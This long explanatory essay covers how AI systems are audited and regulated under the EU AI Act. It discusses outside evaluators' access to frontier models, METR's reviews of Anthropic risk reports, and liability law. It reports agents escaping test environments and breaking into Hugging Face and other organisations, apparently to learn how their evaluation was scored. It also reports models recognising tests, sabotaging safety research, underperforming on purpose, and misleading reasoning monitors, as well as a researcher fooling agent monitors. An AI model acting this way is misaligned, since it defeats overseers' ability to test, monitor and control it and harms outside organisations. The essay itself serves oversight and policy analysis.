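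It is difficult to hide a test from the system being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent it had placed in an isolated environment, with countermeasures against snooping, still identified AISI by name and inferred who was operating it. Nobody has shown that a CV-ranking tool behaves differently under test, but 50 CVs that differ only in the name would be easy to recognise as a bias test.

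### Watching real use and reading the model's reasoning

One response to these problems is to check how the current version of the system performs on real cases. The hiring-tool firm could ask recruiters to re-read 250 randomly chosen applications each month without seeing the scores. If they found no failures in a year and the system wasn't updated in that time, those 3,000 cases would put the failure rate below 0.1%. But any failure they found would already have affected an applicant.

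deVadoss adds a refinement against systems that recognise audits. The auditor secretly picks at random which real cases to check, and publishes a coded record of the choice that nobody can read or alter until later. Since the system handles the audited cases before anybody examines them, it has no way of telling them from the rest. The audit therefore measures the failure rate in actual use, as long as somebody independent can judge afterwards which outcomes were wrong.

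Monitoring can also miss incidents. When Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had reached outside systems, it first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth, a break-in from January 2026, which it discovered only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This wider search found the same four incidents and, reassuringly, no others as serious.

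A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Mythos 5 often generated arguments that the maintainer was simulated. One was based on a settings file for an AI coding assistant in his project, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the earlier incidents, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look justified.

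Written reasoning is still useful evidence. In April 2026, AISI examined cases in which a model continued sabotage of safety research that it had already begun. In 65% of Claude Mythos Preview's cases, the reasoning revealed something that the visible work concealed, compared with 5–8% for two other Claude models. An auditor who saw only the finished work would have missed this. But the same model produces both the reasoning and the behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify the reasoning.

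Measurements of activity inside a model's network would not depend on what the model writes. Suppose such a measurement could detect when a model classifies a run as a likely test, and it did so in 600 of 1,000 clean runs. The auditor could set those aside and calculate a bound of 0.75% from the other 400, instead of 0.3% from all 1,000. The higher bound would be more defensible, but only if somebody had first established how often the measurement is wrong. The auditor would also need much deeper access to the model than most outside evaluators get.

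### A failure rate with an expiry date

deVadoss proposes to build these limits into the claim of conformity itself. Under the AI Act, a provider declares that its system conforms. Under his proposal, it would state a maximum failure rate for one exact configuration, under a described pattern of use, with a confidence level and an expiry date. For the hiring tool, the claim might look like this.

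| Part of the claim | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Version 2.3, with a named version of the supplier's model and fixed settings |
| Pattern of use | 60% office jobs, 30% nursing jobs, 10% warehouse jobs |
| Failure limit | Plainly wrong scores in fewer than 1% of cases |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Expiry | After 100,000 applications |
| Fallback | Recruiters read every CV themselves |

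The firm could support this claim with 299 tests without a failure, or with more tests if a few failed. The claim would lapse on its expiry date, or earlier if the configuration changed or monitoring raised an alarm, and the fallback would then take over. An employer could learn far more from this claim than from a CE marking. For example, a company that hires only warehouse staff would see immediately that the claim does not apply to it.

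deVadoss objects that the Act does not say how confident anybody should be in a finding of conformity or how long it holds. The second half of the objection is fair for the hiring tool, which its maker assesses once and then only after a substantial modification. It is too strong for biometric systems and regulated products, since certificates from notified bodies expire after four or five years. Those periods are the same for every system of a given class, however quickly it changes.

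Frequent renewal gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of retesting, equivalent to two years of monthly updates for the hiring tool. In the simulations, 30% of the versions were exactly at the failure limit and should not have passed. With the same test each time, at least one bad version passed in 23% of the simulations. Making the test stricter each round cut this to 1%, but then only 21% of the good versions passed.

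A third method relaxes the test after each pass and tightens it after each failure. It limits the expected share of bad versions among those that pass. In the simulation, it did slightly worse than simply repeating the test, passing fewer good versions and more bad ones. But its guarantee also holds for other mixtures of good and bad versions. deVadoss does not recommend one method over the others because he regards the choice between their guarantees as a matter of policy.

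He also warns against judging a system by its incident count alone. If the firm withdraws a failing tool, AI incidents fall, but recruiters then have to read the CVs, which costs money, and they make mistakes too. A regulator that ignored the expense and the human mistakes would see every withdrawal as an improvement.

The proposal has not been tested on a real system, since all of deVadoss's results come from simulations and proofs. It would also need institutions that do not exist. Someone independent would have to decide which rejections were wrong, and someone would have to see enough real applications to check whether they match the described pattern of use, which raises privacy questions. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. If they counted only errors about individual applicants, a tool could stay within its limit while shortlisting far fewer women than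 men.

A stated failure rate suits a product like the hiring tool, which makes many similar decisions that people can check one by one. It works much less well for the Code's large-scale harms, because a single failure could be catastrophic and no practical number of tests could show that the rate is low enough. A provider can instead argue that its model lacks the ability to cause the harm, and in 2024 AISI published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. But the argument depends on tests that reveal everything the model can do, and a cap on computing power or a model that deliberately underperforms could make it look safer than it is.

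## What do outside evaluators of frontier models get to see?

How much tests reveal about what a model can do depends partly on what the company lets the testers use. A tester who can only type prompts into the finished product may get a refusal without learning whether the model can do the task. The Code of Practice therefore has rules on access as well as testing.

### What signatories must arrange

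Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory to appoint independent evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing by its own staff. The evaluators need expertise in that risk, experience testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect any trade secrets they see.

The first of two exemptions, mentioned earlier, covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It applies risk by risk, so a new model that is no better than its predecessor at biology but much better at hacking still needs outside testing for cyber offence. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in 2025, so an older model can qualify even if no outsider ever tested it. The new model's benchmark scores must be no more than negligibly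 higher than the reference model's, which means the exemption should seldom apply to a company's most capable release. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

The second exemption is for a company that looked for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. It can then proceed without an outside evaluation, but must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Appendix 3.5 doesn't specify how much uncertainty to add, so a company could acknowledge it and still reach the same decision.

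Appendix 3.4 sets out what evaluators should receive:

- **Access.** Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information.** Evaluators should get the model's specifications, relevant training data and earlier test results, as far as the risk and the method call for them.
- **Time.** At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
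- **Resources.** These include computing power, staff, and engineers who can find the software bugs that make a model look less capable than it is.

The company must not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission. Otherwise it could train its next model on the test questions.

### From prompts to company records

The Code leaves open how much access is "appropriate" in a given case. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make the term more concrete by dividing access to the model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. The table adds company records, which access to the model cannot replace.

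| What the evaluator can use | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The released product | How the safeguards respond to ordinary users | Abilities behind the safeguards, and any danger before release |
| Prompts to an unreleased model (black box) | Dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards | Rare behaviour and abilities the model conceals |
| Some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word (grey box) | How close the model comes to a dangerous answer it seldom gives | What further training could bring out |
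| All internal activity, and the ability to fine-tune (white box) | What a thief with a copy of the model could make it do | How the company uses and monitors the model |
| Company records and staff | Whether monitoring works and what has already gone wrong | Anything the company failed to record |

Suppose a model gives a short dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 200 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.999^200 ≈ 0.82). An evaluator with grey-box access can calculate the answer's 0.1% probability directly.

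Evaluators with black-box access can often tell a refusal from a lack of ability if the company gives them a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and lets them read its reasoning. White-box access helps with models that recognise tests, because evaluators can retrain a suspect model or examine its internal activity as well as its answers.

Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three levels. AL1, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update. AL2, grey-box access with substantial information, might suit a large jump in capability. AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, is for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. The researchers believe these levels match three meanings of "appropriate" in the Code: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. A company could read the Code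 less generously.

A review of published evaluation reports, mostly from 2025, found that outside evaluators often had only black-box access, limited information they could not verify, and days instead of weeks to do the work. The evaluation organisation Apollo and the UK's AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some other recent evaluations allowed more time and access to the model's reasoning. Because the review relied on published reports, it could describe only what companies and evaluators had chosen to disclose.

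### Why companies hold back

Companies give evaluators limited access partly for security. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to defeat them, and a leak would pass that knowledge to attackers. Evaluators are also targets. In a security update, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses for public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses.

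Companies also limit access to protect trade secrets. Outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Providing access also takes up the time of employees who could be working on the next release.

Charnock and colleagues answer each concern. An interface can let evaluators run some grey-box and white-box tests without giving them the model's parameters. Contracts can require confidentiality, and evaluators can use accounts that expire or read documents in a supervised room. A single contact person and standard terms would save staff time. The researchers conclude that companies can probably manage the risks, as other industries do.

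That seems right for documents, since auditors in other industries routinely read confidential files on site. It is less certain for the most sensitive tests. Secure enclaves (sealed computing environments) could in principle let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but they require everyone to be online at the same time. The researchers acknowledge that such tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

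Anthropic has tried the simpler solution of bringing evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. They work on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

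Earlier work shows that evaluators can learn things in this way that they could not learn by sending prompts to Claude. METR's progress report for June (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that current models would find it very hard to do this undetected, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

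Even preparing records for an outside evaluator can uncover incidents. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth break-in by a Claude model, which came to light while the company was assembling transcripts to share with METR.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, says the report is 186 pages long and notes that Anthropic had raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model with aims its developers did not intend causes a catastrophe. The rating does not cover how fairly a model ranks job applicants.

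Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight main claims, which work as layers of defence:

- The models probably have no strong abilities that they could use covertly.
- The misalignment Anthropic knows about would cause little expected harm.
- Severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, present in most situations, is very unlikely.
- Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations would also cause little expected harm.
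- If known misalignment, or the kind limited to certain situations, did lead towards a catastrophe, safeguards would probably prevent it.
- For unknown misalignment present in most situations, the safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to do so.

The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk. One limitation the company lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

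Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They had agreed to do it before the October announcement and did not have the employee-like access. METR (2026) had also used its own measurements of the model in an earlier review, which covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The October review would not by itself satisfy Appendix 3.5, which requires evaluators to test the model.

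METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The argument therefore weakens with each more capable model. If it had rested on good training or reliable monitoring, it might also have applied to a somewhat more capable model with the same training and monitoring.

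Jurkovic and colleagues also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. As with New York's bias audits, though, a veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because the public never sees the ones a company blocks.

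### Agreeing with a conclusion without finding it proved

METR's two findings are compatible, because an evaluator can believe that a risk is low and also think that the company's evidence is weak support for that conclusion.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator thinks before any testing that there is a 3% chance a model is dangerously misaligned. The company's tests come out clean for 95% of safe models, but also for 80% of dangerous ones. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

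0.03 × 0.80 / (0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 2.5%

An evaluator can truthfully report that the risk from a model is probably low even if testing reduced the estimated probability that it is dangerous only from 3% to 2.5%. If only 5% of dangerous models could pass the tests, a clean result would reduce that estimate to about 0.16%. To judge a safety report, a regulator needs to know how often a dangerous model would have passed, which the evaluator's overall verdict doesn't show.

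In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought that AI could dangerously speed up research long before it replaced the researchers.

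Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Some of that evidence emerged only after the model's release, so it could not have justified the release.

A provider that quoted only METR's agreement in its Model Report would leave out the criticism that the AI Office most needs to follow up.

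### Deeper access, thinner publication

Evaluators can get better access without the public learning more. In November METR published two further studies of Anthropic, both based on a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying the information could help other developers move faster.

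*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report and shows how much can depend on the private text. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public sentence was defensible, but it made the speedup seem more certain to be below two than Anthropic's own researchers thought it was.

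The contract at least allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This term is valuable because, without it, readers could not tell whether a report was missing important evidence. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

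Anthropic and Cotra (2026) disagree about what outside evaluators are for. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything, because some information would help attackers or competitors, so it gives evaluators deep access and relies on them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. She works with METR but writes in her own name.

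Cotra thinks that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. An evaluator's verdict therefore depends on difficult scientific judgements that other scientists should be able to check. Publishing evidence would also let competitors copy good safety practices and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts some limits on what evaluators publish. For example, METR described its methods in its report on the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but left out the prompts it had used.

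Her case is stronger for measurements than for attack methods or training details. Anthropic could often publish how many dangerous actions its monitors missed without explaining how to evade the monitors. For information that has to stay secret, a second evaluator with the same access could check the first one's judgement. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

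### Grading the audit itself

Readers of an audit report need a way to tell how independent the audit was. The levels in Charnock and colleagues describe how much an evaluator saw and for how long. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: who controls the auditor, how far the auditor relies on the same technology as the system under audit, and who could have falsified the evidence. The table gives the scales for control and evidence.

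| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company reviews itself | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same managers | Logs that the provider controls and could alter |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | Records that nobody can alter unnoticed once they are filed |
| 3 | An organisation that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable access rights | Records from secure hardware that also prevents invention beforehand |

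An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. METR's October review would score at most 2 for control, because METR had no enforceable right of access, and at most 1 for evidence, because it relied on a report that Anthropic wrote. Its overall grade would therefore be at most 1. This is a reason for caution about the review's reassuring findings, but it matters less for the critical ones, since a company has little reason to invent evidence that its monitoring is weak.

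The technology scale deals with a newer problem. Auditors increasingly use AI to check AI, and two copies of a model tend to have the same blind spots. If the system and its auditor each miss a share p of faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss the same fault with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each check has a 20% chance of missing a fault, the chance that both miss it is 4% if the misses are unrelated, 12% if their correlation is 0.5, and 20% if it is 1, in which case the auditor adds nothing. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, ten of them are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment. The review may catch errors in the reasoning, but it is poor evidence about faults that Claude models share.

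Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit, using a human team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs, would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on several assumptions, including that 90% of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's. Nobody has measured this in real audits, so their ranking of audit designs deserves more trust than the percentage.

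Taking the lowest of the three grades keeps a company from hiding weak evidence behind a prestigious auditor, but it also discards information, since an outside auditor and an in-house team that both rely on the provider's logs would each get a 1. A report should therefore give all three grades, along with the level of access. A high grade doesn't mean the system is safe. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that even a well-protected audit yields "only well-attested irrelevance" if it addresses the wrong question.

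They also distinguish between whether a record is authentic and whether it is complete. In one collection of 3,413 web addresses, the reading software had stopped at its size limit on 74 of them. A signature on such a record would prove that nobody had altered it, but the record would still cover only part of the page. They want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. Anthropic's first search for break-ins had this kind of gap. The transcripts it covered may all have been authentic, but it left out at least one relevant set.

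## What is conformity evidence worth once something goes wrong?

METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it, but the AI Office doesn't need a company's agreement. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents about a general-purpose model and test the model itself, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. National authorities will have similar powers over high-risk systems, and courts can order a company to give its files to someone its product has injured.

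### What the AI Office can demand from a model company

Suppose a company's Model Report states that no agent could leave its test environment unnoticed, and then one does. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company remains responsible for the answers even if its lawyers write them.

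If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The Office can also evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, its independent expert advisers. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

These evaluators can get far more access than the Code of Practice guarantees. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access that may include the model's parameters, its source code, the computers that run it and everything the company's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. When it chooses experts, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible,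 but the people who know these models best often have such contracts.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request new safeguards, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. A separate clause on measures to comply with the Act mentions Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation of the model, not just evidence of gaps in the company's paperwork, to order better safeguards. The company can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

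In urgent cases where there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, for instance by keeping a model off the market. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must impose the fine within five years of the conduct, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

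The Commission can fine a model provider only for intentional or negligent conduct, so a provider has an argument against a fine if its records prove that it tested carefully and followed its own framework. Its records could also hurt it if they show that it ignored its own warnings.

The maker of the hiring tool can start some of this itself by complaining to the Commission. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model and think its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. If the provider refuses to supply the information listed in Annex XII, the firm can use this channel instead of bringing a lawsuit it probably couldn't afford.

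### When a compliant system is still a risk

For AI systems, the procedure starts with Article 79 (reproduced by ai-act-law.eu). If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk, it must check whether the system meets all the Act's requirements. If the system doesn't, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it.

Article 82 of the AI Act applies to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must first consult the national body that protects the rights concerned, such as an equality body. It then requires the company to remove the risk from every copy it has sold in the EU. The European Commission reviews the national measure and decides whether it was justified.

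Suppose the hiring tool finds 80% of qualified men and 80% of qualified women, which is the measure its maker chose, and its technical file is in order. An equality body then discovers that employers using the tool interview hardly anyone who has taken two years off to care for a relative. The authority might find no breach of Articles 9 to 15, because the maker identified this risk, reduced it somewhat and recorded why it accepted the rest. The authority could still order the maker to change the tool.

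In Article 82, EU lawmakers accepted that a system can meet every requirement and still be unsafe. EU product law has had similar clauses for years, but this one matters more for AI than for lifts because the Act leaves so many decisions to the provider, including how much risk is acceptable. Article 82 lets an authority disagree with the provider about that risk without first proving that the provider broke a rule.

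A presumption of conformity therefore doesn't protect a firm from such an order. The authority can accept that the firm followed a harmonised standard covering the relevant requirements and still issue the order. A certificate from a notified body doesn't prevent this either.

An authority can use Article 82 only if it notices the risk, and it will often depend on the provider's own monitoring to do so. The article sets no fine for having sold the system, which seems fair if the company met every requirement. It will apply to few systems before December 2027, when the first high-risk requirements take effect. Older tools that are exempt from those requirements appear to be exempt from Article 82 too, because the Act does not apply to their operators until the design changes significantly. An authority would have to use other laws against them.

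### The AI Office as a supervisor of products

If the model company sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, would use these powers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, gives the Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority, including those under Article 82, over the systems it supervises.

It also lets officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such power for models. The Office could therefore search a company's Dublin premises because of its chat assistant, but apparently not because of the model inside it. Companies that don't comply with its orders face daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, which could be €5 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion.

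A national authority that suspects one of these systems does not comply can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. The Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance and on binding commitments, including any penalties. Customers will then be able to compare a vendor's certificate with what officials found.

The Omnibus also changes who picks the assessor for a small group of systems. If a system under the Office's supervision needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays the body directly. Taking the choice of auditor away from the audited company was one of the changes that researchers tested on pollution auditors in Gujarat.

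### The break-ins of summer 2026

The first real test of the Act's powers over models concerns AI agents that got out of their test environments. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. It did not find a fourth case, from January, until August.

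Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, who relies on reporting by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She did not name the companies. The requests covered three topics:

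- security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of
- external evaluation
- how companies monitor the use of their models

On 9 October the European Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of models.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission sent the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. It is unclear whether these were separate from the AI Office's first formal requests of 24 August. The Commission asked for more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

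That last question suggests that the voluntary documents had settled little. A regulator needs to know early whether anyone in its territory was a victim, and the Office was still asking months after the disclosures. Even an honest and complete account of what Anthropic knew in July would have left out the January break-in. The Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company had warned the Office that its agents might escape or had assured it that they would not.

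On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or be delayed until January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". As of early December, it had not announced proceedings, and opening them would not mean that either company had broken the law.

### Does the Act cover tests inside a company?

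The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply to these incidents. Article 2, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, contains two exemptions for research. One covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so it is unlikely to cover a commercial model. The other is more useful to the companies because it covers any research, testing or development activity before a model or system goes on the market or into service. According to the preamble, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, this includes research aimed at a product.

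Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubted in October whether the Commission could act, because both sets of incidents happened during tests. On a plain reading they have a point, since evaluating an unreleased model is testing before release, whatever the agent does during the evaluation.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real organisations, so it may not apply. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well. The exemption also ends at release, so it would not cover further tests of a model that was already on sale. Whether it applies may therefore depend on the incident.

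Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, thinks one could argue that the Act applies as soon as a company deploys a system internally. On this view, agents that already do a company's everyday work are in service, even if customers can't buy them. This argument would help the Commission only if the agents were doing such work when they escaped, and an evaluation looks more like testing than use.

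The Commission's best argument may be Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the duty covered nothing before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which fits this reading. The companies could reply that an exemption from the whole Act must also limit Article 55, and that a provider can assess development risks when it prepares a release.

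The Commission could avoid much of the dispute by looking at what each company did when it later released a model. If the company knew that the model, or a closely related one, had escaped from a test, it had to take the escape into account in its Model Report. Leaving it out would be a failure at the time of release, when the exemption clearly no longer applies.

Timing could also help the companies. OpenAI disclosed its break-in in July, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone and the Commission's promise of good faith towards signatories of the Code still applied. A false or incomplete answer to a formal request would be easier to punish, because the Commission can fine a company for that alone.

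### When an injured person goes to court

Fines do not compensate injured people, but they can seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to older products. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

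A person can claim under the directive only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and damage to data not used for professional purposes. Discrimination and purely financial loss are not enough by themselves, so an applicant whom the hiring tool wrongly rejects will usually have to sue the employer under equality law. Companies cannot claim, so Hugging Face could not use the directive against OpenAI.

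Medical software is a better example. Suppose that in 2029 a hospital uses a program that looks for tumours in scans. A notified body has certified it, and its maker followed harmonised standards. The program misses a tumour in a 74-year-old man, and his treatment starts eight months late.

At first the patient knows almost nothing about the program. But if he presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, such as a radiologist's opinion that the tumour was easy to see, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form people can understand. If the company fails to disclose the relevant evidence it has, the court presumes that the product was defective.

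Suppose the technical file reports these tests on scans that contained tumours:

| Patients | Scans with a tumour | Tumours found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or younger | 950 | 919 | 96.7% |
| Over 70 | 50 | 41 | 82.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 960 | 96.0% |

The company advertised the 96%. It recorded the lower figure for older patients and accepted it as a remaining risk.

The patient can now argue that the company broke the AI Act, for example because its test data did not represent older people well enough or the program was not accurate enough. A court must presume a defect if a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred. Requirements on accuracy and data quality in a medical product would probably qualify. A missing signature on the declaration of conformity would not trigger the presumption, because the signature requirement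 is not meant to prevent missed tumours.

This argument depends on when the product went on sale. The Act's requirements for AI in medical devices apply only from August 2028, so a patient harmed by a product sold before then would have to rely on a breach of medical device law instead.

The presumption of conformity makes a breach of the Act harder to prove, but the patient doesn't need to prove one. A product is also defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and compliance with safety law is only one of the things a court considers. The court could decide that 74-year-old patients are entitled to expect a program that finds their tumours about as reliably as it finds other patients' tumours.

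If the evidence is still too technical after disclosure for an injured person to prove a defect or its link to the injury, they may only have to show that the defect or link is likely for a court to presume it. The company can try to rebut any such presumption.

### What a certificate is worth as a defence

The directive gives companies a defence if their product was defective because the law required the dangerous feature. That would be hard to show under the AI Act, which lets providers choose their own metrics, thresholds and level of acceptable risk. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a company could not claim that the standard required it to accept 82%.

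A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. It would fail here because the company's own test found the problem. Careful procedures are not enough, because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, regardless of what this company knew.

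The documents described in earlier sections would therefore have quite different uses in the patient's case.

| Document | How it could help the company | How it could fail or hurt the company |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body's certificate | Evidence that the assessed version met the Act's requirements | Does not cover later versions or settle what patients may expect |
| Presumption of conformity | Makes a breach of the Act harder to prove | Leaves the other ways of proving a defect open |
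| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Suggests that the company kept good records | Careful management is no defence when liability does not depend on fault |
| Technical file and test reports | May show that the program worked well for patients like him | May reveal a weakness the company knew about |
| Monitoring records | May show a quick response to problems | May reveal earlier complaints |

The company remains responsible for defects caused by software updates under its control, and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. If the company behind a general-purpose model supplied a defective component, the patient can sue that company too. Neither company can use a contract with the hospital to limit what it owes him.

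The disclosure rules cover only evidence the company still has, so missing records may leave the patient without evidence. If he learns of the missed tumour eight months later, the six-month minimum for keeping logs will have passed, and the record of how the program processed his scan could lawfully have been deleted.

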